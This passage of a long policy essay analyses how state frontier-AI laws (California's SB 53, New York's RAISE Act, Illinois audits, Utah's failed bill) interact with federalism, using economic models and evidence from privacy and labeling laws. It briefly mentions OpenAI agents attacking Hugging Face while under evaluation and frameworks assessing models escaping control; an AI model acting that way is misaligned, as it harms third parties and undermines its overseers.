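His reply deals well with the threat to incorporate elsewhere. The bill applied regardless of where a company was incorporated, and many Californian technology companies, including OpenAI, were already incorporated in Delaware. A company could have escaped the bill by withholding its models from California, but it would have given up about an eighth of the American population.

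The warning about engineers and entrepreneurs is harder to assess. The letter included no estimate of how many would leave. The bill's safety requirements imposed no duties on engineers, so they had none to escape by moving. A founder who moved to Austin would still have had to meet the requirements once a model passed the thresholds and the company did business in California. But founders may have seen the bill as a sign of how California would treat them in the future, and some of the rules they might fear, such as income taxes and employment law, do depend on location.

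OpenAI's main argument, as Kwon wrote, was that federal agencies have the expertise to judge risks from weapons and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. This argument did not depend on anyone leaving. Kwon accepted a role for states in dealing with deepfakes and hiring bias, and in helping to build data centers, where a company's location does matter.

### What developers have moved

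Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody found out whether it would have driven companies out of California. SB 53 is a weak test of whether regulation makes companies leave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in the Bay Area, but the law costs them so little that they would have had hardly any reason to move even if moving had exempted them from it.

A headquarters is also easier to move than the people who do the work. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, but in 2023 it announced that its engineering headquarters would be in Palo Alto. AI researchers also have reasons to stay near each other. Most of the leading AI companies are in California, and the state's courts refuse to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore change jobs without moving, and a company that leaves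 on its own loses easy access to these people. If several large developers left together, California would be less attractive to those that remained.

Developers are much freer to choose where they train models. Before SB 53 became law, OpenAI's partners were building a huge data center for it in Abilene, Texas. Amazon was building one for Anthropic in Indiana, and xAI had opened its own in Memphis, Tennessee. These places had land and electricity, and the developers could keep their researchers in California. A California rule that applied only to training on computers inside the state would not have covered any of these sites.

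### The contest for data centers

States openly compete for data centers, mostly by exempting the equipment from sales tax. Virginia's legislative audit commission put the cost of the state's exemption at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. In Texas, the expected cost for fiscal 2025 rose from $130 million to $1 billion in about two years. These exemptions cover many kinds of data centers, including those that store files or run websites.

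The exemptions seem to influence where companies build. The Virginia commission estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state without it. The national gain is smaller, because companies would have built many of those data centers in other states. A typical data center also employs only about 50 people once it is running, so much of the return to the public comes from the taxes that states are giving away.

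Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* predicts that states will either slash AI regulation to attract investment or use it to extract favors. The second danger is plausible because companies cannot move a data center after building it. The article's example is a hypothetical law against storing private data in Northern Virginia, which would put great pressure on companies with data centers there. A company that foresees this will want firm promises before it builds. Virginia's tax exemption runs until 2035, and the largest investors can keep it longer.

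The prediction that states will weaken AI regulation is less convincing for frontier safety rules. A weaker safety statute would not help Virginia attract a data center, because a developer that trained there would still have to obey the laws of California, New York and Illinois. States therefore compete on taxes, electricity and planning permission, much as Revesz would expect, and a federal safety law would not end that competition. States are more likely to compete by weakening rules on the local effects of data centers, such as noise and diesel exhaust, because those rules apply only where the data center is located.

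### What a developer can still threaten

New York and Illinois both passed frontier AI laws stricter than California's SB 53, whereas states racing to weaken their rules should have passed milder ones. In 2026, the sponsors of the three laws jointly asked companies for an independently verified agreement on the pace of development, according to a press release from Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. However, New York and Illinois had few developers' headquarters to lose. California is a better test, and its law is the mildest of the three.

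California's mild law is consistent with a race to the bottom, but the cost-share model also predicts a mild law in a state that hosts many developers, even if none of them could move. A race to the bottom requires legislators to believe that developers might leave. Newsom did not cite the risk of developers leaving as a reason for his veto, although he opened his veto message with the number of AI companies in California.

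A threat to leave can influence officials even if the company never acts on it. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked their plan to restructure the nonprofit-controlled company. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. When Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in October that he would not oppose the restructuring, he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won. The dispute concerned charitable assets, over which a state's power depends heavily on the organization's presence there. But Bonta valued the company's presence enough to negotiate for it, and he also enforces SB 53.

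A market-access rule is also weaker when a developer uses a model internally without selling it, though the model can still do harm. The attack on Hugging Face that Wiener's office cited in its press release happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents, and no customer had directed them. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to California. New York's law requires some connection to the state, so a model built and used only in Texas could fall outside it.

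California might also have trouble enforcing its rule on such a model. The pork law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2023 applied to meat sold in California, and a model that nobody in California buys or uses involves no comparable sale. The state could argue that a developer selling other models to Californians must disclose the risks of all its models, but no court has settled the question. For now, having researchers in California limits a developer's ability to avoid the rule this way. An engineer in San Francisco who works with a model running in Texas is using it in California, so the developer would have to move its researchers as well as its computers to put its unreleased models beyond the state's reach.

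## California's market and the race to the top

A developer that cannot escape California's rule by moving must still decide whether to follow it in the other 49 states. If it does, people in Ohio get the protection that California's legislature chose. When many companies do this, or other legislatures copy the rule, one strict state can start a race to the top.

### Vogel's California effect

The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and from 1977 let other states adopt them in place of the federal ones. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to roughly California's level and again let California go further. Vogel saw something similar in Europe, where German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for American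 customers supported stricter limits.

The name now covers two processes. In the de facto effect, companies apply one jurisdiction's strict rule everywhere, even where no law requires it. In the de jure effect, other governments enact the rule.

People often cite California's car standards as an example of companies following one state's strict rules everywhere. But Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, points out that Vogel was instead describing how carmakers that had to meet a strict standard in one place had a reason to lobby for it in others. Frankenreiter also doubts that carmakers ever followed California's limits everywhere. In 2020 the state's motor vehicle department was still warning buyers that many manufacturers made cars that met federal standards but not California's. New York also had a political fight over adopting California's limits, which would hardly have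 been necessary if every new car already complied.

The distinction matters because a de jure effect leaves other states a choice. Ohio's legislature can decline to adopt a statute like California's, but it cannot easily stop OpenAI from running its whole business by California's rules.

### Bradford's five conditions

The law professor Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union and called it the Brussels effect. She lists five conditions under which a jurisdiction can set standards for other places through its market alone. It needs a large market, strict rules, and the capacity to enforce them. The targets of the rules must be unable to leave. Divisibility must also be low, meaning that a firm cannot cheaply comply in one place while behaving differently in others.

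California produces about 14 percent of US economic output, and its share of the country's AI use is probably higher. Axios' *California is among the top states for AI use* (2025) reports that the state accounted for about 25 percent of American use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in September 2025. That was 2.13 times the share expected from its working-age population. Singulariki's *AI in California*, an unofficial and undated website, puts the share at 17.6 percent for the free and Pro versions of Claude. Both figures cover a single company's product, so they are only a rough guide to the market, but either would make California expensive for AI developers to abandon.

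The state's capacity to enforce SB 53 is less impressive. California's Department of Justice asked for $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funds for its work under the law, including about $250,000 a year for consultants, and planned to start hiring once the money was approved, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. The governor's 2026-27 budget gave the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, 1,914 positions, according to California Senate Budget Subcommittee No. 5. But the office's divisions deal mainly with disasters and homeland security, so the total doesn't measure how many people can judge a report about an AI model.

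Companies do not always obey even well-known Californian laws. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, generally requires companies that sell personal data to put an opt-out link on their websites. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites of 496 American companies that were probably subject to the law. By July 2023, 147 of them had shown no such link. Some had a lawful reason, but fewer than 30 percent of those without a link claimed that they did not sell personal data. SB 53 covers far fewer companies, which makes them easier to watch, but safety tests happen inside the company, where outsiders cannot check them as easily as a link on a homepage.

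SB 53 meets the third condition only compared with other American laws, and only temporarily. When Newsom signed it, it was the only state law on frontier developers, and therefore the strictest. The European Union's rules were already stricter. Their heaviest duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and they cover risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI counted three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. These counts may be too low because developers rarely publish their training compute. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also have stricter laws than California.

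The fourth condition holds for any model that a developer sells in California, because the customers stay where they are, but not for a model that the developer uses only internally.

### Customers and headquarters

Bradford's theory is about a jurisdiction's power over companies that want to reach its customers. The European Union had to rely on this power in AI because most of the leading developers are American. California has this power too, but it is also home to the developers. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, argue that this makes the state one of the two jurisdictions best able to bind them, along with the federal government.

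SB 53's whistleblower protections show how California can influence AI companies through their headquarters. Many of the employees who assess catastrophic risks for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work in the Bay Area. If one of these companies stopped selling to Californians, it would still employ these workers in the state, and California could still forbid it to punish them for speaking up. Their disclosures may protect people in every state.

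California's influence over companies headquartered in the state does not extend to foreign developers. DeepSeek is based in China, so California has no local staff to protect, and anyone can download its models, so there is often no sale to regulate. DeepSeek's models also fell below SB 53's computing threshold when Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote, although federal tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

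New York and Illinois will test Bradford's theory better than California can. Few developers have headquarters in those two states, so if developers obey their stricter rules, the reason is more likely to be access to customers. When developers obey California's law, it will be hard to tell whether they do so to keep that access or because they are based there.

### Which duties spread?

A company extends a strict rule to all its customers if doing so costs less than running two versions of its business. Suppose that a company has yearly sales of *R*, of which a fraction *m* are in the strict state. Complying costs a fraction *v* of the sales it covers, and keeping two versions costs *F* a year. Following the rule everywhere adds *v*(1 − *m*)*R* to the company's costs, so it will do this when

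*v*(1 − *m*)*R* < *F*.

If a rule costs 1 percent of sales and California provides 12 percent of them, a company with $500 million in sales would pay $4.4 million a year to follow the rule outside California. A company with $20 billion in sales would pay $176 million. The larger company is therefore more likely to offer a separate version in California, unless the cost of a second version rises in proportion to sales. But some duties cost the same regardless of the number of customers. Once a developer has written a safety framework, applying it to users in Ohio may add no cost. In that case *v* is close to zero, and even a small saving from uniformity is enough to justify following the rule everywhere.

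| Duty | What a California-only version would require | Divisibility |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide safety framework | Separate safety procedures for the same model | Low |
| Requirement on training | A second trained model | Low |
| Independent audit | An audit that ignores work done for other states | Low |
| Incident report | A report to California's agency and no other | High |
| Restriction on release | Blocking users in California | High |

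A safety framework is hard to divide because it covers work done before a model has any users, such as protecting the model from theft.

A requirement on training is even less divisible, at least if it affects the early stages. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of the European Union's proposed AI Act by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, argues that when a rule forces a change early in development, a company that wants two versions has to duplicate everything that follows. A filter, by contrast, can be added or removed at the end for each country. Before the act became law, the study forecast that parts of it would have both de facto and de jure effects. It considered de facto effects especially likely for large American technology companies whose systems the act would class as high-risk. American companies have since delayed some AI products in Europe,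 which is the opposite of what a de facto effect would produce, though they mostly blamed European privacy and competition law.

Incident reports are easy to divide by state. A developer needs one system for detecting incidents, but it can limit its reports to the states that require them. SB 53 keeps the reports out of public records, so officials in Ohio may learn little from them beyond what California chooses to share.

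A developer can also confine a restriction on release to one state. Online companies can usually tell where a customer is, partly from payment details. Frontier developers already control who uses their most dangerous models. According to CSIS, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted organizations in April 2026, and in June the federal government ordered the company to block access for people who were not US citizens. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release high-risk models in the state. If that provision had survived, a developer could have released such a model in the other 49 states. New Yorkers would have been unable to use it but still exposed to cyberattacks that someone in New Jersey carried out with it.

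### When companies split their markets

The best evidence about the de facto effect comes from privacy law. In May 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people new rights over their data, such as the right to have a company delete it. Google and Facebook announced changes for users everywhere, and many commentators took this as proof of a Brussels effect. Frankenreiter tested whether other companies had done the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week for about two years, including 357 that served Americans and had no duty to give them European rights.

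Many of the American privacy policies changed around the start of the GDPR. In the two weeks around that date, the websites replaced or added almost 20 percent of their policies' text on average. But much of the new text applied only to Europeans. Airbnb, for instance, offered in 2018 to erase any user's data on request, but in 2019 it limited the offer to users "in certain jurisdictions".

Frankenreiter then had 150 of the American websites' policies coded by hand for nine requirements of the GDPR. By October 2018, 52 of the policies met more than half of the requirements for European users, and only 10 did so for Americans. The 150 policies met an average of 2.98 requirements for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. Fifty-eight of the websites treated Europeans better.

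Frankenreiter found that websites with more visitors were more likely to extend European rights to Americans, and that the share of visitors from Europe made no clear difference. If the reason were the cost of running two systems, as the theory holds, small websites and those with many European visitors should have been the most likely to do so. Dating and adult websites were also more likely to extend the rights, probably because their users care a great deal about privacy. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may have wanted to reassure customers or to persuade American politicians that a new law was unnecessary.

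His study could not detect changes that never appeared in a privacy policy. A company may find it harder to offer a redesigned website only to Europeans than to give only them a legal right, and another study found that websites around the world used fewer outside data services after the GDPR took effect. Even so, his results are evidence against the idea that companies will always follow the strictest rule because it is simpler.

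The behavior of the largest companies matters most for frontier AI, and four of the five biggest online services chose to apply the GDPR's protections globally. But a company can reverse such a choice more easily than it can escape a technical constraint. If New York required something much more expensive, a developer that had followed California's rule everywhere for the sake of its reputation might start to treat states differently.

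Tran and colleagues examined whether websites extended the protections of California's privacy law to Americans in other states. They visited 1,016 websites twice a month from January through July 2023, using internet connections in California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Illinois. Of the 581 websites that showed an opt-out link in at least one state, 453, or 78 percent, showed it in all five, including Illinois, which had no comparable privacy law at the time. Only nine websites showed the link in California alone.

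The link was sometimes useless to people outside California. When a user in Illinois clicked Walmart's link and selected that state, the website displayed a message that the request was not available there and that Walmart was "advocating for a national law". Tran and colleagues did not test how often this happened, because opting out on hundreds of websites would have been too difficult. Their result is therefore compatible with Frankenreiter's earlier one. A company loses almost nothing by showing everyone a link, but it may lose advertising revenue each time someone uses it.

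Companies have also split the market in response to Illinois law. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans or fingerprints, and lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the dog recognizes faces. Google excluded the state in 2018 when it offered a feature that matched selfies with paintings, and Meta later turned off some of its camera effects there. However, Facebook shut down its face recognition system everywhere in 2021, after agreeing to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the act. It cited wider public concern, so the Illinois law was probably only part of the reason.

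Vermont had more influence over food labels with a much smaller market, about 0.2 percent of the US population. Before its law on genetically modified food took effect in July 2016, General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide, because separate packages for one state would raise its costs. Campbell, Mars and Kellogg made similar announcements. Coca-Cola instead planned to let some less popular drinks become temporarily unavailable in Vermont.

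Market size cannot explain why companies printed Vermont's labels everywhere but withheld products from Illinois, which has about 20 times as many people. Adding a few words to a package costs little, and when a food company prints a box, it may not know which state the box will end up in. A company can turn off face recognition by location, and leaving it on in Illinois could lead to enormous damages. SB 53 resembles Vermont's law in requiring companies to publish information. Companies would probably withhold products from a state that limited what AI models could do, as they did from Illinois.

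### What developers did after SB 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework describes how the company assesses the risk that its models will help with cyberattacks or weapons, or will escape control, and how it protects the models from theft. It has no separate procedures for Californians. Anthropic said it would use the same document to comply with other laws, as one would expect if a framework is hard to divide by jurisdiction.

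Most of SB 53's content was not new. Anthropic had followed a voluntary safety policy since 2023, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had also published safety policies before the law took effect. SB 53 mainly changed the legal consequences. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers may have to make their published safety protocols more specific and combine them into one framework, and they may face civil liability for misleading statements.

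In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before 2026, a company that broke a promise in its safety policy usually risked only bad publicity. It now risks a lawsuit from California's attorney general, and people in every state benefit if that makes the company more careful.

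However, the law may also encourage developers to promise less. Anthropic kept its older voluntary policy alongside the new framework and said the voluntary one might go beyond what the law requires. Keeping both is sensible for a company that wants to try new safeguards without risking a penalty each time it changes its mind, but it means the document with the clearest legal force may not contain the company's most ambitious commitments.

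SB 53 adopted developers' existing practices as its standard, and outside assessors rated those practices poorly. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. SaferAI, another group that rates developers, scored the best company's risk management at 34 percent. Copying these practices nationwide would raise the standard for a developer that had none but do little to improve the leading companies.

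It is also hard to credit California with what the developers published. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, and its code of practice commits signatories to much the same kind of framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused, so Meta's behavior should give a better idea of what SB 53 achieves by itself.

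### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act is the closest copy of California's law, but it started out stricter. Earlier versions banned the release of high-risk models, required developers to hire outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers. CSIS reports that the final text dropped all three provisions. The act's threshold for a catastrophe also fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, to match California's. The lower threshold made New York's law broader, but on most other points following California made it weaker.

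CSIS calls this a possible "lock-in effect". Once California had a law that the industry could accept, legislators elsewhere had a reason to settle for a law like it. Singer and Phillips-Robins had predicted in October 2025 that SB 53 would help the RAISE Act's supporters, because they could argue that New York should at least match California. Both accounts may be right, since SB 53 may have made it easier for Hochul to sign a law and harder for the legislature to keep its original bill.

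Illinois used California's law as a starting point but added yearly independent audits. California's legislature had added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. This is what a race to the top should look like, although the leader in this case was Illinois.

The similarities do not prove that California's market caused the others to follow. In Vogel's account, companies that already meet a strict standard lobby for it elsewhere. Anthropic came close to this in 2025, when it supported SB 53 and published a model transparency law that it recommended to state, federal and foreign governments. But CSIS gives more weight to people than to markets. State legislators coordinated their bills, and the same academics, companies and campaign groups advised several governments. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting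 of Europe's code. Some of the common features also originated outside California, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations, which first appeared in a 2023 executive order signed by President Biden.

The spread of these laws has stopped in Utah. Doug Fiefia's bill, HB 286, used the same thresholds as SB 53 and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue and required plans to protect children from chatbots with at least a million monthly users. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

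The letter is the most likely reason the bill failed, though nobody can know how the senators would have voted without it. Utah had no large frontier developers to lose, and the bill required little that such developers did not already have to do in California. Republican voters were not obviously hostile either. In June, Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, though the election was about more than his AI bill. Democrats control the legislatures of all three states that have enacted frontier AI laws. A president can apparently discourage legislators of his own party from passing more of these laws, though he cannot repeal existing ones by letter.

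Utah also had little leverage through its market. Anthropic found that people there used Claude 3.78 times as much as expected for the state's population, the highest ratio of any state. But Utah has only about 1 percent of the US population, so it still accounted for less than 4 percent of US Claude use.

### Does up mean better?

If a rule is indivisible, developers have to follow the strictest version that any important state enacts. That version may be too strict even if every legislature is trying to do what is best for the country. Suppose that the best rule is 10 units strict, as in the earlier examples, and that 50 states each enact an honest estimate of it. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around the best rule, with a standard deviation of 2 units. Developers would have to follow the strictest of the 50 rules, which would be about 14.5 units strict on average,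 and the country would lose about 21 percent of the possible gain. If it used the average of the states' estimates instead, it would lose about 0.1 percent.

The result changes if legislatures tend to choose weak rules. Suppose the states make the same random errors but aim for only 5 units on average because they ignore the benefits to outsiders. If the strictest rule, at about 9.5 units, applied nationwide, the country would lose only about 1 percent of the possible gain, compared with 29 percent under a typical state's rule. Frankenreiter argues, without numbers, that a tendency to follow the strictest rule can correct for politics that protect people too little but does damage where politics already work well.

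Bradford uses this argument to defend the Brussels effect. She accepts that it can override what voters elsewhere have chosen, but thinks business has too much influence in American politics and that European rules help restore the balance. But the same mechanism can also spread bad rules. In an article for ProMarket, Frankenreiter warns that the same costs that lead a company to give everyone better privacy could also lead it to censor speech everywhere. A state could try to make developers train their models to avoid a political subject, and the models might then avoid it in other states too.

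The two-share model predicts the strictest rules in states with few developers, so the strictest state is also unlikely to be the one with the most to lose from them. About 96 percent of Americans live outside Illinois and cannot vote for its legislators. If Illinois's audits improve how developers handle every model, those people share both the added safety and whatever costs the developers pass on.

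The rules that developers follow can also come from more than one state. Frankenreiter explains that when no state's law is the strictest in every respect, a company that wants to treat everyone alike must follow a combination of laws. From 2028 this would mean California's protection for whistleblowers, New York's authority to write further rules and Illinois's audits. No legislature has voted on this combination as a whole, though each has weighed its own part.

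Defenders of the state laws reply that this exaggerates a small burden. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill a "very light-touch approach", and the state Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. The highest published estimate of the paperwork cost under New York's original bill was a tiny fraction of a large developer's revenue. If disclosure costs so little, people in other states lose almost nothing when California requires it on their behalf.

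Defenders of the state laws also compare them with the developers' voluntary policies, which would be the alternative because Congress has enacted no safety law for frontier developers. Ohioans had no vote on SB 53, but they had no vote on those policies either. In the simple model, a rule leaves the country better off than no rule unless it is more than twice as strict as the best one. A duty to publish a safety plan and follow it is unlikely to be near that limit.

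This is a good defense of SB 53 and most of New York's law. It is less complete for Illinois's audits, whose cost nobody has measured. It would not apply to an expensive state rule on how developers train their models, but none of the three statutes contains such a rule.

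## Federal failure and state experiments

The case for a national rule has so far depended on Congress weighing every American's gains and losses and acting on them. Congress doesn't do this perfectly, so a state may have good reason to make its own rule even if its residents want the same thing as other Americans. States may also learn by trying different rules.

In the school-inspection example, the states did better only because the central government had to treat them alike. Ventura (2019) points out that without that restriction, the older theory would recommend centralizing everything, which he calls absurd. Later economists assumed the central government could vary its policies from place to place, but asked how representatives of different places would vote.

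### A legislature of local representatives

Besley and Coate (2003) presented the best-known model of this kind in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*. They argued that sharing costs creates conflict between citizens in different places, which their representatives carry into the legislature. Simpson (2020) works through the formulas in a set of seminar slides, *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*.

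Two states with equal populations each provide a public good, such as parks, at a cost of *p* per unit. If State 1 provides *g*₁ units and State 2 provides *g*₂, a typical resident of State 1 with *x* dollars left for everything else has utility

*x* + *m*[(1 − *k*) ln *g*₁ + *k* ln *g*₂].

*m* measures how much people value parks, and *k* measures the spillover. Residents care only about parks in their own state when *k* is 0, and equally about parks in both states when *k* is 0.5, its highest value. If people in the two states have the same tastes, the ideal amount is *m*/*p* units of parks in each state.

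A state acting alone pays for all of its own parks and ignores the benefit to neighbors, so it provides only (1 − *k*)*m*/*p*.

Each state has one representative in the central legislature, with an even chance of controlling the budget. That chance represents the luck of belonging to the winning coalition in a larger legislature. Taxpayers in both states share the bill equally, so the winner's state pays only half the cost of its own parks. The winner's state receives 2(1 − *k*)*m*/*p* units and the other state receives 2*km*/*p*.

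The table assumes that the ideal is 10 units in each state. It gives the welfare loss as a percentage of what the two states would spend on parks under the ideal policy.

| Spillover *k* | Each state acting alone | Legislature: winner's state, other state | Loss, states alone | Loss, legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 units | 18 and 2 units | 0.5% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 7 units | 14 and 6 units | 6% | 9% |
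| 0.4 | 6 units | 12 and 8 units | 11% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5 units | 10 and 10 units | 19% | 0% |

The legislature always provides the right total, 20 units, but puts too many of them in the winner's state. Larger spillovers reduce this waste because the winner's constituents then want good parks in the other state too. The legislature does better than states acting separately once *k* exceeds about 0.32.

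The two representatives might instead cooperate and maximize their combined welfare. Voters would then have a reason to elect someone who wants more spending than they do, since people in the other state pay half the cost. With no spillovers, each state would elect a representative who values parks twice as much as its voters do, and each would end up with 20 units. Cooperation still helps on balance, because the legislature now does better than separate states once *k* exceeds about 0.24.

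Oates's theory gives states no advantage over the central government when tastes are identical, but Besley and Coate's model gives them one if spillovers are small. The spillover from frontier model safety is close to its maximum, however, so a representative has little reason to promote the safety of models in their own state and neglect it elsewhere. Besley and Coate's model is more useful as a warning about federal AI spending with local benefits, such as grants for teacher training or the choice of where to build a testing laboratory.

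*Optimal Fiscal Federalism in the Presence of Tax Competition* (Janeba and Wilson, 2010) models a similar legislature, but with many public goods to provide and with competition between states for capital in place of spillovers. In its main model, states should always provide some of the goods, because a state with only a few goods to pay for can keep its taxes low and so loses little revenue when capital leaves. States' tendency to compete too hard for business is therefore a poor reason to take every task away from them.

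### Why legislatures overlook local benefits

In *Distributive Politics and the Costs of Centralization*, Lockwood (2002) studied a legislature with many members who vote on bundles of projects. He found that its choices respond too little to how much nearby residents value each project.

Suppose five states each want a flood wall that would help nobody outside the state. The walls cost $40, $45, $50, $55 and $60 million in States A to E. Each wall is worth $70 million to its own state, except State E's, which is worth $500 million. Every state pays a fifth of whatever the legislature approves. A majority forms around the three projects that cost outsiders least, so A, B and C get their walls. State E pays $27 million toward them and gets nothing. The five states gain $75 million in total, but would have gained $530 million if each had built its own.

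The outcome changes when a project benefits every other state by more than that state's share of the cost, because those states then have their own reason to vote for it. If exactly one project does this, the legislature funds only that one. Larger spillovers can therefore reduce the number of funded projects from three to one.

Ventura uses a closely related model to argue that a decision should go to whichever level of government ignores less of a policy's effects. A state government counts the local effects and ignores the effects on outsiders. A central legislature does roughly the reverse, because the people who live where a policy applies are a small minority of the voters it represents.

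A rule on frontier developers might cost California $100 million, net of the safety benefits to Californians, and be worth $900 million to the other states. California would reject it and Congress would pass it, which is the right result. If the rule were worth only $50 million to the other states, Congress would still pass it, even though California would be right to reject it. The spillovers from frontier safety seem large enough to favor Congress, although nobody has measured the cost to California or the benefit to other states.

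Congress has passed no law regulating frontier developers, although the argument so far implies that it would regulate them too eagerly, since most of its members represent states with few such companies. Ventura deliberately leaves out whether politicians serve their voters, and the legislature in his model votes on every proposal. In the real Congress, most bills never reach a final vote, and a bill generally needs 60 of 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. For frontier AI, the lack of any federal policy has been a more immediate danger than the one these models identify, a federal policy that neglects local interests.

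### Comparing imperfect rules

Banzhaf and Chupp compared state policies with the best possible uniform federal pollution price, not with the federal policy actually in force, so their finding that the uniform price does better does not settle whether federal or state regulation is preferable. A fair comparison has to allow for mistakes by both federal and state governments.

Let *f* be a federal rule's strictness as a fraction of the best strictness, *s*\*. In the benefit-share model, the country loses a fraction (1 − *f*)² of the attainable gain. If a state rule binds developers nationwide and its strictness is a fraction *r* of *s*\*, the loss is (1 − *r*)². The state rule is better whenever *r* is closer to 1 than *f* is.

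In the earlier example with two shares, the state that hosts most developers chose a rule one fifth as strict as the best one, so *r* = 0.2. The table compares this rule with two federal outcomes, using the same illustrative numbers.

| Rule in force nationwide | Fraction of the best strictness | Net gain to the country | Attainable gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress displaces state law and adds nothing | *f* = 0 | $0 | 100% |
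| State rule | *r* = 0.2 | $180 million | 64% |
| Federal rule at half strength | *f* = 0.5 | $375 million | 25% |

A mediocre federal rule can therefore be a large improvement on a weak state rule, and even a weak state rule is much better than no rule at all. Federal rules can also be too strict. At *f* = 1.8, the country would lose 64 percent, the same as under the state rule.

The order of events also matters. Suppose Congress displaced the state rule first and might enact the half-strength rule later. The country would gain on average only if the chance of enactment were above 48 percent. Even if Congress were certain to act, delay could erase the gain. During a ten-year ban on state rules, like the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, the federal rule would have to arrive within about five years to make up for the protection lost while waiting.

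The state's fraction may also rise over time. If a second state's law raised *r* from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss would fall to 16 percent, and replacing both laws with a federal ceiling at half strength would make the country worse off. If state law were too strict, at *r* = 1.6, the loss would be 36 percent and the same federal ceiling would help.

Nobody knows the values of *f* and *r*. California's value is probably low, because SB 53 mostly turned developers' existing practices into legal duties. The federal value would depend on enforcement as well as the text of the law. A federal agency with access to classified information about weapons could improve safety more than a state agency could under the same text.

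States tend to step in when Congress fails to act. Agrawal and colleagues point to state proposals on immigration and wealth taxes that followed failed federal attempts, and suggest that voters facing gridlock want decisions made more locally. Frontier AI fits this pattern, though a state that acts because Congress hasn't may still choose a poor rule.

### Lobbying in one capital or in fifty

A win in Washington settles an issue nationwide, so companies have good reason to concentrate their money and best lobbyists there. If states make the rules, an industry that wants no regulation has to win in every large state, because one state's conditions for access to its market may be enough to change how developers behave everywhere.

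If the industry has a 90 percent chance of blocking any given bill, it will usually defeat a federal bill. But if ten large states each consider a bill and the outcomes are independent, its chance of blocking all ten is only 35 percent. Dividing authority makes it much harder for a lobby to prevent all regulation.

However, the same arithmetic applies to bad bills. A union, a rival company or a badly informed campaign group has ten chances to get what it wants instead of one. The outcomes in different states are also not independent, because the same trade associations work in many state capitals, and a letter from the White House was probably enough to stop Utah's bill.

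State legislators may also be easier to persuade than members of Congress. They usually have fewer staff and attract less press attention, and a big local employer matters more to a state than to the country. A large developer can also afford to send people to fifty capitals, which small advocacy groups have trouble doing.

The short history of frontier AI laws does not show that either level of government is more vulnerable to lobbying. Developers escaped SB 1047 and the strictest parts of New York's bill, but Illinois still passed its audit requirement, and the Senate rejected a moratorium that many technology companies wanted. Fear of lobbying is a stronger reason to keep state authority if industry pressure would probably result in no law at all than if Congress seems likely to pass a reasonable one.

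### States as laboratories

In a 1932 dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Economists call the idea laboratory federalism. According to *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007), Oates listed experimentation among the three main benefits of decentralization. He returned to the subject in his 1999 essay.

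The argument for state experiments is that when nobody knows which policy works, fifty states can try several at once, and the others can copy the one that succeeds. A central government that has to use a single policy everywhere can test only one at a time. States therefore have a useful role even if all Americans agree about what they want from AI regulation.

States do copy each other's laws, but not always carefully. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, recounts that ten states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors. If states adopt each other's laws without checking the results, their experiments produce little knowledge.

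### Why states wait for each other

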